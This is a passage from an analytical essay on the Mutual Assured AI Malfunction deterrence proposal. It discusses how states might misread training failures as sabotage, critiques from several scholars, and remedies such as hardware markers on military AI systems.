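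Publicly announcing a readiness to sabotage AI projects would therefore make it harder to pass sabotage off as ordinary technical failure. A developer that had never considered an attack might abandon a promising method after several failures, but one that had read about MAIM would check its computers and try again. Secret sabotage works best against an unsuspecting rival, so states would have to choose between it and an open threat, which works only on a rival that expects to lose.

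Mueller asks how to stop the saboteur. A state that expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. However, attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less, which would make them less tempting. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of larger attacks would be believable. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and so might not attack at all.

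### Mistaking failure for sabotage

Training runs can go badly for ordinary reasons, such as bad data or faulty chips. Suppose an undisturbed run goes badly 20% of the time and a sabotaged one 80% of the time. If a developer thinks its rival sabotages 5% of runs, a bad result raises the probability of sabotage to 17%. If it thinks the rival sabotages 30% of runs, the same result raises the probability to 63%, and the developer may well tell its government that it is under attack.

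Conversely, a state may mistake sabotage for an accidental failure, as Iran did at Natanz. This keeps the peace for a while, but the state wastes money and may punish innocent staff. It may also react more strongly if it later learns that the attacks went on for years.

Critics of MAIM have focused on a different misreading, in which a state misjudges how close its rival is to superintelligence. In the essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss a real breakthrough, because chips and data centres reveal little about better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Arnold also worries that if each side fears the other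 could win too quickly for anyone to notice, each has a reason to strike first.

Wildeford and Delaney add that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A rival's models improve gradually, so it is hard to say which improvement should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as one trigger. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a trigger need not be exact. The United States has never specified precisely which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

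Their main reply is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want inspections and continuing talks to reduce the uncertainty. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but is less reassuring about the near future, because states might start sabotaging one another before agreeing on any inspections.

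Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a partial remedy in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Leading states and companies would agree to give military AI systems distinctive hardware or technical markers, so that rivals could tell them from civilian ones. This could prevent some attacks on harmless projects, though a state that wanted to hide a military system could leave the markers off.

Silence would make these mistakes harder to correct. A government that publicly accuses a rival has to offer some evidence, and the accused can reply. A private accusation also lets the accused reply, and is less embarrassing for both sides. The most dangerous response would be for a victim to tell no one and retaliate in secret. If it had mistaken an ordinary software fault for a rival's attack, that rival would see its own AI program attacked for no apparent reason and might retaliate in turn.
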